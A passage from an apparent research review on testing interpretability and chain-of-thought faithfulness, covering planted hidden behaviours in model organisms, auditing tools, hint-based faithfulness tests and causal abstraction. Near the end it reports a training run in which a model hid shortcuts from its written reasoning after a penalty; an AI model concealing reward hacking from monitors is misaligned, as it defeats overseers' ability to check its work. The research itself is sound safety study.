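*Pando* suggests why the other tools failed. In the car scenario, after accounting for which fact it was and its value, whether a fact belonged to the rule explained a further 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most 2.3 per cent for the SAE and logit-lens scores. An SAE or logit-lens tool may detect that the model represents the car's colour without showing whether colour affects the answer.

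The gains should not be overstated. Without looking inside the models, a simple program scored 77.1 per cent on those that gave no explanation. It searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers and took a vote among their predictions, although it had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a tree. For rules using four facts, every tool in the table scored between 56 and 61 per cent, while always giving a model's more common answer could score up to about 60 per cent.

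*Pando* also proves a limit on what any tool can add:

0 ≤ (best accuracy with the tool) − (best accuracy without it) ≤ √(I/2).

Here I is how much information the tool's output adds about the model's answer to a new input, beyond the examples, the model's explanation and the input itself. If a tool only repeats the explanation, I is zero and so is the possible gain. The left side holds because an ideal investigator can ignore a useless tool. Real investigators can't always do this, as honesty steering showed in *AuditBench*, so measured uplift can be negative.

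### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

In the original Marks game, asking the model to continue a text about its own odd behaviour exposed relevant information in 11.4 per cent of samples. The same technique almost never worked on the Llama replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues. The replication used a different base model and training method, and either could explain the difference in results.

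In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined such differences systematically. In this field, a "model organism" is a model trained to have an unusual behaviour so that researchers can study it. The team planted three harmless behaviours in two language models with about a billion parameters each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

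They used seven training methods. Six gave the model additional training on example conversations, descriptive documents or preferences between pairs of responses, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, mixed the behaviour into the data for one of the model's original training stages. In total they compared 61 models.

A behaviour that appears more often is easier to find, which could explain some of the differences in *AuditBench*. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it at similar rates. For example, the models with the Italian preference showed it in roughly 9 to 15 per cent of responses about food, compared with 3 per cent before training. The team also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared in unrelated conversations.

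They then trained 96 more models by distillation, in which a fresh "student" model learns from responses written by a "teacher" that already has the behaviour. For each model, an activation oracle interpreted activations from prompts unrelated to the behaviour, and another language model tried to identify the behaviour from the oracle's answers. The table shows the average success rates.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Success rate |
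|---|---|
| Direct training (all methods) | 41.1% |
| Distillation (all teachers trained directly) | 16.3% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on preferences | 5.6% |

The oracle was about two and a half times as successful on the directly trained models as on the students, although both showed the behaviours about equally often. Its average success rate was also low, at 10.8 per cent, on models made with the more realistic seventh method. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary additional training may leave an easily readable trace because its data has an unnatural style. A student learns from the teacher's normal responses, so it may not inherit that trace.

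Other tools also gave very different results depending on the training method. How the methods ranked by how easy their planted behaviours were to find depended on the behaviour, the base model and the tool. Mixing in unrelated data, a common way to make planted behaviours harder to find, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it substantially lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data usually had little effect, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the main results.

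The models were small and the behaviours harmless, so the figures may not apply to larger models with dangerous behaviours. But the finding undermines any claim that a tool which succeeds on models trained in one way can uncover hidden behaviour in general. The main tests also let the tools compare each model with an earlier version that lacked the behaviour. Auditors of a real model often have no such version, and the tools generally did worse without one.

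### What defenders of planted tests can reply

Researchers can respond to this variation by testing tools on more kinds of models. *AuditBench* already uses four training procedures, and Szablewski and colleagues recommend adding distilled models and matching how often each behaviour appears. Their evidence against the existing planted tests also comes from planted behaviours.

Planting a behaviour also lets researchers recognise a failed audit. If investigators find nothing in an ordinary model, they may have missed something or there may have been nothing to find. Anthropic therefore uses planted behaviours to measure how much its auditing agents miss, though it accepts that these behaviours may not resemble those of real models.

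*Pando* makes the narrower defence that failure in an easy setting is informative. Its rules depend on a few clearly named facts, so a tool that can't find them is unlikely to work on something more complicated. This is a good reason to take the poor results seriously, but it doesn't justify similar confidence in the successes. The argument also assumes that real behaviours are harder to find than planted ones, which may not be true of behaviours that no one has trained the model to conceal.

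Comparing tools on the same models is fairer than comparing scores from different studies, because the difficulty is the same for every tool. But the best tool can still depend on which models are used. Text completion was far ahead on *AuditBench* models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. Nobody knows which training procedure, if any, best imitates how unwanted behaviour arises in practice. This is one reason to test the same tools on behaviour that nobody planted.

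## Do explanations predict how a model's decision would change?

An explanation of a model's decision usually implies something about how the model would treat inputs it hasn't been given. If a lender's model rejected an applicant because of a low income, it should accept a similar applicant with a high income. Anyone who can run the model can check this, so the test works on ordinary models, which have no record of planted behaviours to check an explanation against. *Counterfactual simulatability* is the extent to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour on altered inputs.

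Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, measure it with a second language model, called the simulator. The simulator sees an input x, the model's output y, an explanation e and an altered input x′, and guesses the model's output on x′. The benefit of the explanation is then

(share of correct guesses from x, y, e and x′) − (share of correct guesses from x, y and x′).

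The subtraction is necessary because a capable simulator can often guess correctly without any explanation. An explanation that only restates the input and output should score about zero.

Researchers find the right answer by running the model on x′, so they don't need to know how the network works. This only shows the model's behaviour, so a wrong account of the mechanism can still predict well if none of the altered inputs expose the error. The test can still separate the effects of features that always occur together in the data, such as income and district in the earlier lending example, because researchers can write the missing cases themselves and run the model on them.

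### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Most earlier tests of this kind altered one thing that researchers had put in the prompt themselves. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues instead built an automated procedure, CHIVE, that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use:

1. Run the model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
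2. Have another language model read the responses and flag something unexpected that happens in at least 30 per cent of them. It also writes a fixed yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, run the model 30 times after each edit, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a judge model score how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard the weakly supported ones.

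One investigation examined a coding error that Gemma 3 seemed to make because of misleading parameter names. The function randomNum(max, min) picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 said it returns a number from 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses.

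Other edits tested rival explanations. The error rate was 93 per cent when the function appeared alone, so the surrounding code was not the cause. Adding a comment that explained what each parameter did lowered the rate only to 73 per cent. The rate was 57 per cent when the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", and 20 per cent when they were named "range" and "offset". The error therefore seems to depend on how strongly the names suggest the two ends of a range.

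Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. With 30 responses before and after an edit, the measured change has a standard error of up to about 13 points, so leaving out the middle range removes many claims that chance could have mislabelled. The false claims are plausible, because each came from an edit that the agent had thought worth trying.

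They then kept only the claims with a concrete mechanism, an effect that a second agent could reproduce, and an edit that changed only one thing. For Gemma, this reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

### Three tools and no uplift

The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. It read a conversation and a claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call a tool that reads the model's activations up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped investigators in auditing games.

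The table shows the results for Gemma with three predictors. AUROC is the probability that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information given to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
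| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no improvement on a second model, on the unfiltered claims, or when they varied the number of tool calls. They had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, but the tools still did not help.

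The predictors did use what the tools gave them. In one case, Gemma recommended the model MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions did not mention that MiniLM cannot generate text, so the predictor lowered its probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25, and the claim was false.

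In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default setting would not matter. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

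### Why the descriptions did not help

A predictor has to know whether a feature causes the behaviour, but the tools' output almost never included this information. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model read the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. In the descriptions that the predictor had requested, the judge found a statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour for only three claims (0.6 per cent). Including the descriptions for every position in the conversation raised this to only 1.2 per cent. The descriptions usually covered both the feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. SAE features also lacked this connection in *Pando*.

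The judge found at least one weaker clue for 47 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones, but most of these clues seemed to repeat what the conversation already showed. Adding these clues to the prediction from the conversation alone raised AUROC by only 0.001.

When a description did not mention a connection, the predictor tended to predict that there was none. With the autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

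Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this also explains why the same tools do well in auditing games. Training a narrow behaviour into a model often leaves a concept in its activations that is unrelated to the current prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. A model's secret word, for example, stands out because the conversation never mentions it. When behaviour arises naturally, the cause is often a feature of the prompt itself, such as a parameter name. The predictor can already see that feature but needs to know whether it affects the model's decision.

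### How far the negative result reaches

The predictors could read activations but could not change them or run the model on edited prompts. Karvonen and colleagues needed this restriction because editing the prompt would reveal the answer, and changing the activations could come close to revealing it. The result therefore doesn't apply to steering or to the interventions researchers use to test circuits. All three tools also work from activations alone, and the missing connection may be visible only in the weights, or in activations that a better tool could read.

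Nobody knows the best possible score, either. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so it may not be possible to close the whole gap between 0.81 and 1.

The choice of behaviours is another limit, because the filters favour those with a clean, simple cause. Removing the filters did not change the conclusion, but even the unfiltered claims cover only causes testable by editing a prompt.

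Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that the task isn't useful in itself, since anyone with access to the model can run the edit and count the results. They defend it as a proxy. Developers most need interpretability tools for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. If a tool fails on questions with checkable answers, there is little reason to trust it on questions without them. The argument is reasonable, but it is weaker when an auditor only wants to know whether the thought of being tested is present in the activations, because a tool could be good at detecting concepts but poor at showing what they cause.

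Some researchers argue that the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used natural language autoencoders to find the cause of odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training data into English but left the answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, without the cause, to two Claude models trained before that work appeared. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. A description of the behaviour was therefore usually enough to suggest the cause in these cases, though four cases can't show that the tools never suggest anything new.

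### Models that predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to produce training data for two Qwen models, which learned to judge claims about their own behaviour. On new claims, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. This might suggest that the models had learned to examine their own internal states.

One experiment tested whether models have special access to their own workings by training Qwen3-8B and the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and each other. A model with such access should predict itself better than another model trained on the same evidence. Instead, each model predicted the other just as well as the other predicted itself. Earlier studies that used planted hints reached conflicting results on whether models have this access, so the question is still open.

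Asking the models to explain themselves gave worse results. Before training, their explanations did not help any of five simulators predict the effects of edits. After the models were trained on CHIVE's explanations, their own explanations helped the weaker simulators but misled the stronger ones into predicting worse than they would have with no explanation, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. A simulatability score therefore depends on the simulator as well as the explanation.

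### Planted hints and written reasoning

CHIVE found cases where a model's chain of thought was a poor explanation of its answer. Asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

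Researchers usually look for such failures with a planted hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model's answer changes to B, and the change isn't just random variation between runs, they know the model relied on the hint, at least for that question. They then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

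The test assumes that reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) dispute this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that leaving out the hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, though they don't claim that all chains are faithful. For example, a hint might draw the model's attention to a good argument for answer B, which the model then writes out and relies on. The chain would omit what prompted the argument but still describe the reasoning that produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava recommend using causal tests alongside hints.

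Mentioning a hint isn't sufficient either, because a model could claim to follow every hint, including those that made no difference. Hase and Potts therefore combine two rates. Recall is the share of influential hints that a simulator detects by reading the reasoning, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless hints that it wrongly flags. Their score is

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate)).

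A simulator that always answers "influenced" or never does scores zero.

They used this test to train models to write more informative reasoning. When the simulator wrongly predicted what the model would have answered without the hint, the model rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator got it right. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user, and its reasoning did not mention that the user's opinion had swayed it. After training, the model gave the same answer, but it first argued that eating the doughnut was wrong and then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view.

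This training raised the score on hints by 35 points. On one dataset, recall rose from 12 to 87 per cent while the false positive rate stayed below 3 per cent. Hase and Potts then used the same method on a broader set of questions, which a language model had altered, for instance by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The two gains are measured on different scales, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the second is clearly small. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning.

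Hase and Potts found that training raised the score only from 53 to 57 per cent for hints against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 per cent for hints in favour of one. They also saw no transfer between the hint setting and the broader one. The trained models had become much better at reporting one kind of influence, which is useful to someone monitoring for that kind, but a high score on planted hints doesn't show that their reasoning is a good guide to behaviour in general.

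### Damaging the reasoning to see if the answer changes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced another group of scores, which need no hint. The researchers altered the chain of thought and watched what happened to the answer. Their methods included:

- *Filler tokens* replaces the whole chain with dots. If the answer stays the same, the score counts the reasoning as unfaithful.
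- *Early answering* cuts the chain off after each sentence and asks for an answer straight away. If s(k) is the probability that the model gives its original answer after k of the n sentences, the score is roughly 1 minus the average of s(k). A model that gives the same answer wherever the chain stops scores 0.
- *Adding mistakes* inserts an error and lets the model continue from there. The answer should change.
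- *Paraphrasing* rewords the chain. The answer should stay the same.

Except for paraphrasing, these scores assume that reasoning is faithful only if the answer depends on the written text. But a model may be able to answer an easy question without writing anything and still describe correctly how it reaches the answer. Removing the text then doesn't change the answer, just as removing A doesn't change the output of a model that needs only A or B. Unfaithful reasoning can also score as faithful, because an answer can depend heavily on a chain of thought that leaves out the hint that decided it.

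Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate the properties that these scores run together. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they require all of the following:

- *Sufficiency:* the chain settles the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- *Completeness:* once we know the chain, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
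- *Necessity:* changing the chain changes the answer.

A hint that silently decides the answer violates completeness. Filler tokens and early answering test only necessity, so they can miss it.

Jia and colleagues checked their scores on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of its chains and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3 per cent. Most of the scores also ranked Qwen as more faithful. But one necessity score, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities shift when it can't use the chain, ranked the distilled model higher. This is only one comparison between two models, and its standard of faithfulness is itself a hint test.

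The effect of an edit is easier to judge when the correct response is known. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the written steps into the answer. In one task, a model marks each item on a chemistry grading sheet as true or false and adds up the points, so changing one mark implies exactly one new total.

Across 12 models, answers often matched the models' own written steps but did not follow those steps after researchers edited them. On a fact-checking task, models were consistent with their original steps 72 per cent of the time on average, but with both the original and the edited steps only 49 per cent of the time. For the largest Qwen model on a code-execution task, the figures were 74 and 16 per cent, perhaps because it could work out the result directly from the code. Some failures may occur because models struggle to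 apply the rule, since the gap largely disappeared when an external tool applied it. Whatever the reason, a doctor who corrects one line of a model's checklist may find that the diagnosis does not change as expected.

Other researchers have tried to examine the computation more directly. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, erase the information in a reasoning step from the model's weights and measure the effect on its answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compare the SAE features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after reasoning. When the overlap was above the median, removing the shared features had an above-median effect on the answer 54 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected if the two were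 unrelated. Overlap is therefore weak evidence that the answer depends on the shared features.

### Grading the scores against known answers

Many scores are in use, and researchers have begun to test them on chains of thought whose faithfulness they know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by changing the facts a model relies on. Suppose one version of a model has been given the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

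They measured how often each score was higher for the faithful explanation than for the unfaithful one. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows results for two of their four tasks, using Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2.

| Score | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting objects, Qwen | Counting objects, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
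| Filler tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

On the same task, filler tokens looked excellent with one model and did much worse than guessing with the other. No score beat guessing significantly in all eight combinations of task and model. Paraphrasing came closest, doing so in five, but it never exceeded 0.61. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting a chain short can leave nonsensical text, so the model may be reacting to strange input, as image classifiers do when researchers cover pixels with grey.

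A simple simulatability score had an accuracy of 0.08 or less on every task, probably because of ties rather than because it rated the unfaithful explanation higher. The score takes only a few values, so it often gives both explanations the same one, and the researchers counted ties as failures.

These results depend on the edits having worked. The main experiments supplied the false facts in the prompt and used explanations written to match them. A check on how readily each model would produce its supposedly faithful explanation gave good results for fact-checking but poor ones for an analogy task, so the ground truth for that task is doubtful. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on any one score. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses filler tokens and early answering as its main measures and cites Zaman and Srivastava as having found them among the most reliable, but the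 figures for Gemma do not support that claim.

Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, collected over 1,000 chains of thought from four models in four subject areas. Each is labeled as faithful or unfaithful, with the reasons and the steps at fault. They used this collection to compare 11 methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning, including tests that alter the input or the reasoning, scores based on the model's output probabilities, and language models acting as judges. Detection was harder in subjects that depend on knowledge and for more advanced models.

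The labels can be unreliable. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, object that the few existing benchmarks rely on stand-ins for faithfulness, such as how plausible a chain of thought looks or how much it affects the answer. They designed tasks in which the output reveals intermediate steps the model must have taken. For example, if two ways of solving a problem lead to different answers, the answer shows which way the model used, and a chain of thought that describes the other is unfaithful. This gives stronger ground truth than known behaviour because it establishes part of what the model computed, but it works only for tasks built this way.

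The BonaFide benchmark contains 3,066 labelled chains from 10 models on 13 tasks. Most scores were close to guessing, were heavily biased towards one verdict, and did worse on longer chains. The best score for whole chains reached an AUROC of 0.70, meaning that it ranked a faithful chain above an unfaithful one 70 per cent of the time. That may be enough to notice a trend over thousands of chains, but it is a poor basis for trusting any particular one. A different score was best for single steps, with an AUROC of 0.59. Neither worked well in the other's setting, and both were expensive to run.

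### A penalty on what the model wrote

Scores for written reasoning are even harder to interpret if training rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself. Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's chain of thought. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

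Hase and Potts also trained models on their written reasoning, but they rewarded text that revealed what had influenced the answer. The accidental penalty applied when the model wrote about a shortcut, so the model could reduce the penalty by leaving the shortcut out. Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving much better. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

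## Is there one correct explanation to measure against?

Many of the benchmarks described so far mark an explanation wrong when it differs from an answer that researchers already know. Holding explanations of ordinary networks to the same standard requires four premises:

- The network's computation is a fact that doesn't depend on the method used to study it.
- The available tests let only one explanation of that computation pass.
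- When two explanations differ, at most one of them is correct.
- An explanation gets better the more exactly it matches the computation.

Hardly anyone disputes that the network performs a definite computation, since two people who run it on the same input get the same activations. Critics question the other premises, which are needed to get from those activations to a single readable explanation.

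### How many explanations can pass the same tests?

In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if enough data could single out its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation of a given behaviour can pass a given set of tests. If several can pass, more evidence of the same kind cannot show which is right.

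They trained tiny networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An even smaller network with hand-set weights shows how several explanations can fit the same network. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), and outputs h₁ − 2h₂.

| Inputs A, B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
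| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To explain this network as a circuit of logic gates, we have to read each neuron as on or off. h₂ is above zero only when both inputs are 1, so it acts as an AND gate. h₁ takes three values, so its reading depends on the threshold we choose. If 1 and 2 both count as on, it is an OR gate, and if only 2 counts, it is another AND gate. Reading both neurons as AND must be wrong, because both would then be off for the inputs 0, 0 and 0, 1, which lead to different outputs.

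If we read h₁ as OR and h₂ as AND, two accounts of the last step still fit. The output could be 1 when OR is on and AND is off, or whenever the two differ. These rules disagree only when OR is off and AND is on. No input produces that combination, but an intervention can. Suppose we run the network on 0, 0 and give h₂ the value it has for 1, 1. The output is then 0 − 2 = −2. If we count outputs above 0.5 as 1 and the rest as 0, this is a 0. The second rule predicts a 1, so it is wrong.

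Méloux and colleagues ran checks like these exhaustively. In one approach, they looked for circuits that computed XOR correctly on their own, then for every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as gates. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each. In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate steps under interventions. They tried only two algorithms on the same network and found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each.

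As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The search counts every circuit that works, so one counted circuit can contain another. Méloux and colleagues also list all 24 readings of one circuit, and many differ only in the final gate, like the two rules for the hand-built network. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they had passed the kind of intervention test that ruled out one of those rules.

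Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always single one out either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example with two pathways, each sufficient on its own. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't identify a unique explanation there, but intervening on single components does.

### Rival circuits in larger networks

Training a network on more tasks may reduce the number of possible explanations, but many can remain. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though not significantly beyond four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

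Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives in language models with one to two billion parameters. In one example, the model has to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it can give the answer, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the main character. The model then answered "Simba".

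Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. In the Lion King example, four neurons were enough to change the answer of one model, Qwen3-1.7B. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Among the questions where replacing the full group worked, this was true for 3 of 10 with Qwen, 7 of 10 with a Llama model and 7 of 8 with a Gemma model. It happened more often when the model was less sure of its original answer, but Yavuz noticed that pattern only after seeing some of the data.

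Two such subsets may be parts of the same mechanism, like two links in a chain that breaks if either is cut. But the result does show that a group of neurons isn't necessarily "the" cause of an answer just because changing the group changes the answer.

Whether different circuits count as different explanations also depends on what they do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a search method found structurally different circuits when the inputs changed slightly, but that the circuits were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. Interchangeable circuits could be different samples of one mechanism, but circuits that behave differently can't all accurately describe the same computation.

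### When does a simpler algorithm explain a network?

The most developed answer is a theory called *causal abstraction*. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two always give matching results. The usual test works as follows:

1. Choose a base input b and a source input s.
2. Run the algorithm on b, but give one of its intermediate variables the value it has for s.
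3. Run the network on b, but replace the activations that supposedly represent this variable with their values for s.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs that agree. Swapping the carry in the earlier example of 17 + 25 is one such test.

A variable may be spread across many neurons, so researchers first translate the list of activations, h, into new coordinates, φ(h), using a function φ called an alignment map. The intervention computes φ(h) for both inputs, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. If φ is linear, as with the commonly used rotations, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old activations.

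In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a task in which a network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs contain matching objects or neither does, as opposed to only one. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Earlier researchers could not match this algorithm to separate groups of neurons in a trained network, but they could match it after rotating the activations.

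### Matching any algorithm to almost any network

Nothing in the definition requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can.
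- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers.

The proof relies on the map being free to define what a swap does to the network's activations. If every input produces different activations, those activations contain enough information to identify the input. After a swap, the new coordinates usually form a combination that no real input produces, and the map can convert that combination back into any activations. It can therefore be built to return activations that give the output the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only converts the resulting activations into an output.

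Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to see whether this happens in practice. On the task with two pairs, linear maps matched the obvious algorithm much less well in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, which could suggest where the comparisons take place. Non-linear maps matched it nearly perfectly in every layer, so they gave no such clue. A non-linear map even reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

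They also tried a simple algorithm for the IOI task, in which a language model has to choose the correct name from two options. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on language models with random weights, even though these models can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network gives correct answers.

In the experiments, no map gave a good match for an algorithm that first copies one of the objects, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the particular maps they used. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from data or that it will work on new inputs. On the IOI task, a map trained with one set of names failed on sentences with other names.

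### Which maps should count?

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers who use causal abstraction must assume something about how networks store information, not that the method is useless. They add that nobody has a principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They suggest linear maps when researchers have reason to think the relevant features are linear. On the largest IOI model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own, while the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout. They think this intuitively favours linear maps but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

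Geiger and colleagues accept that even a strange map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, since it gives perfect control over the network. But they don't think every such match explains much. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using the obvious algorithm, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up or down. A good explanation of a network should likewise predict what the network does on inputs outside the original test. A map built for a fixed list of inputs gives no reason to expect that its predictions will hold for other inputs.

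This is a convincing reason to restrict the maps, but it doesn't determine in advance which maps to allow. Linear maps are a plausible choice partly because later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly. But some small networks store sequences in a way that linear maps can't recover, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pre-trained large language model.

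Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a map can join two directions that the model uses separately, much as one replacement did in the earlier three-unit network. One direction reflects a difference between inputs, and the other changes the output. Because the map joins them, swapping the first seems to control the output.

In a language model with a billion parameters, they first found a linear map that made the gender of a sentence's subject affect whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb, a connection that makes no sense in English. They then studied two-digit addition in Llama 3.1. They could not find a variable for the carry using only rotations, but they seemed to find one with a slightly more flexible linear map, since swapping the variable's value changed the tens digit as expected.

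However, when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the model still solved 98.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Removing random pairs of dimensions had about as little effect. The researchers could also use the supposed carry to shift answers by amounts other than 10. Models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the removal test doesn't prove that the model didn't use these dimensions. But together, these results are strong evidence that the map had not found the carry.

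### Explanations at different levels

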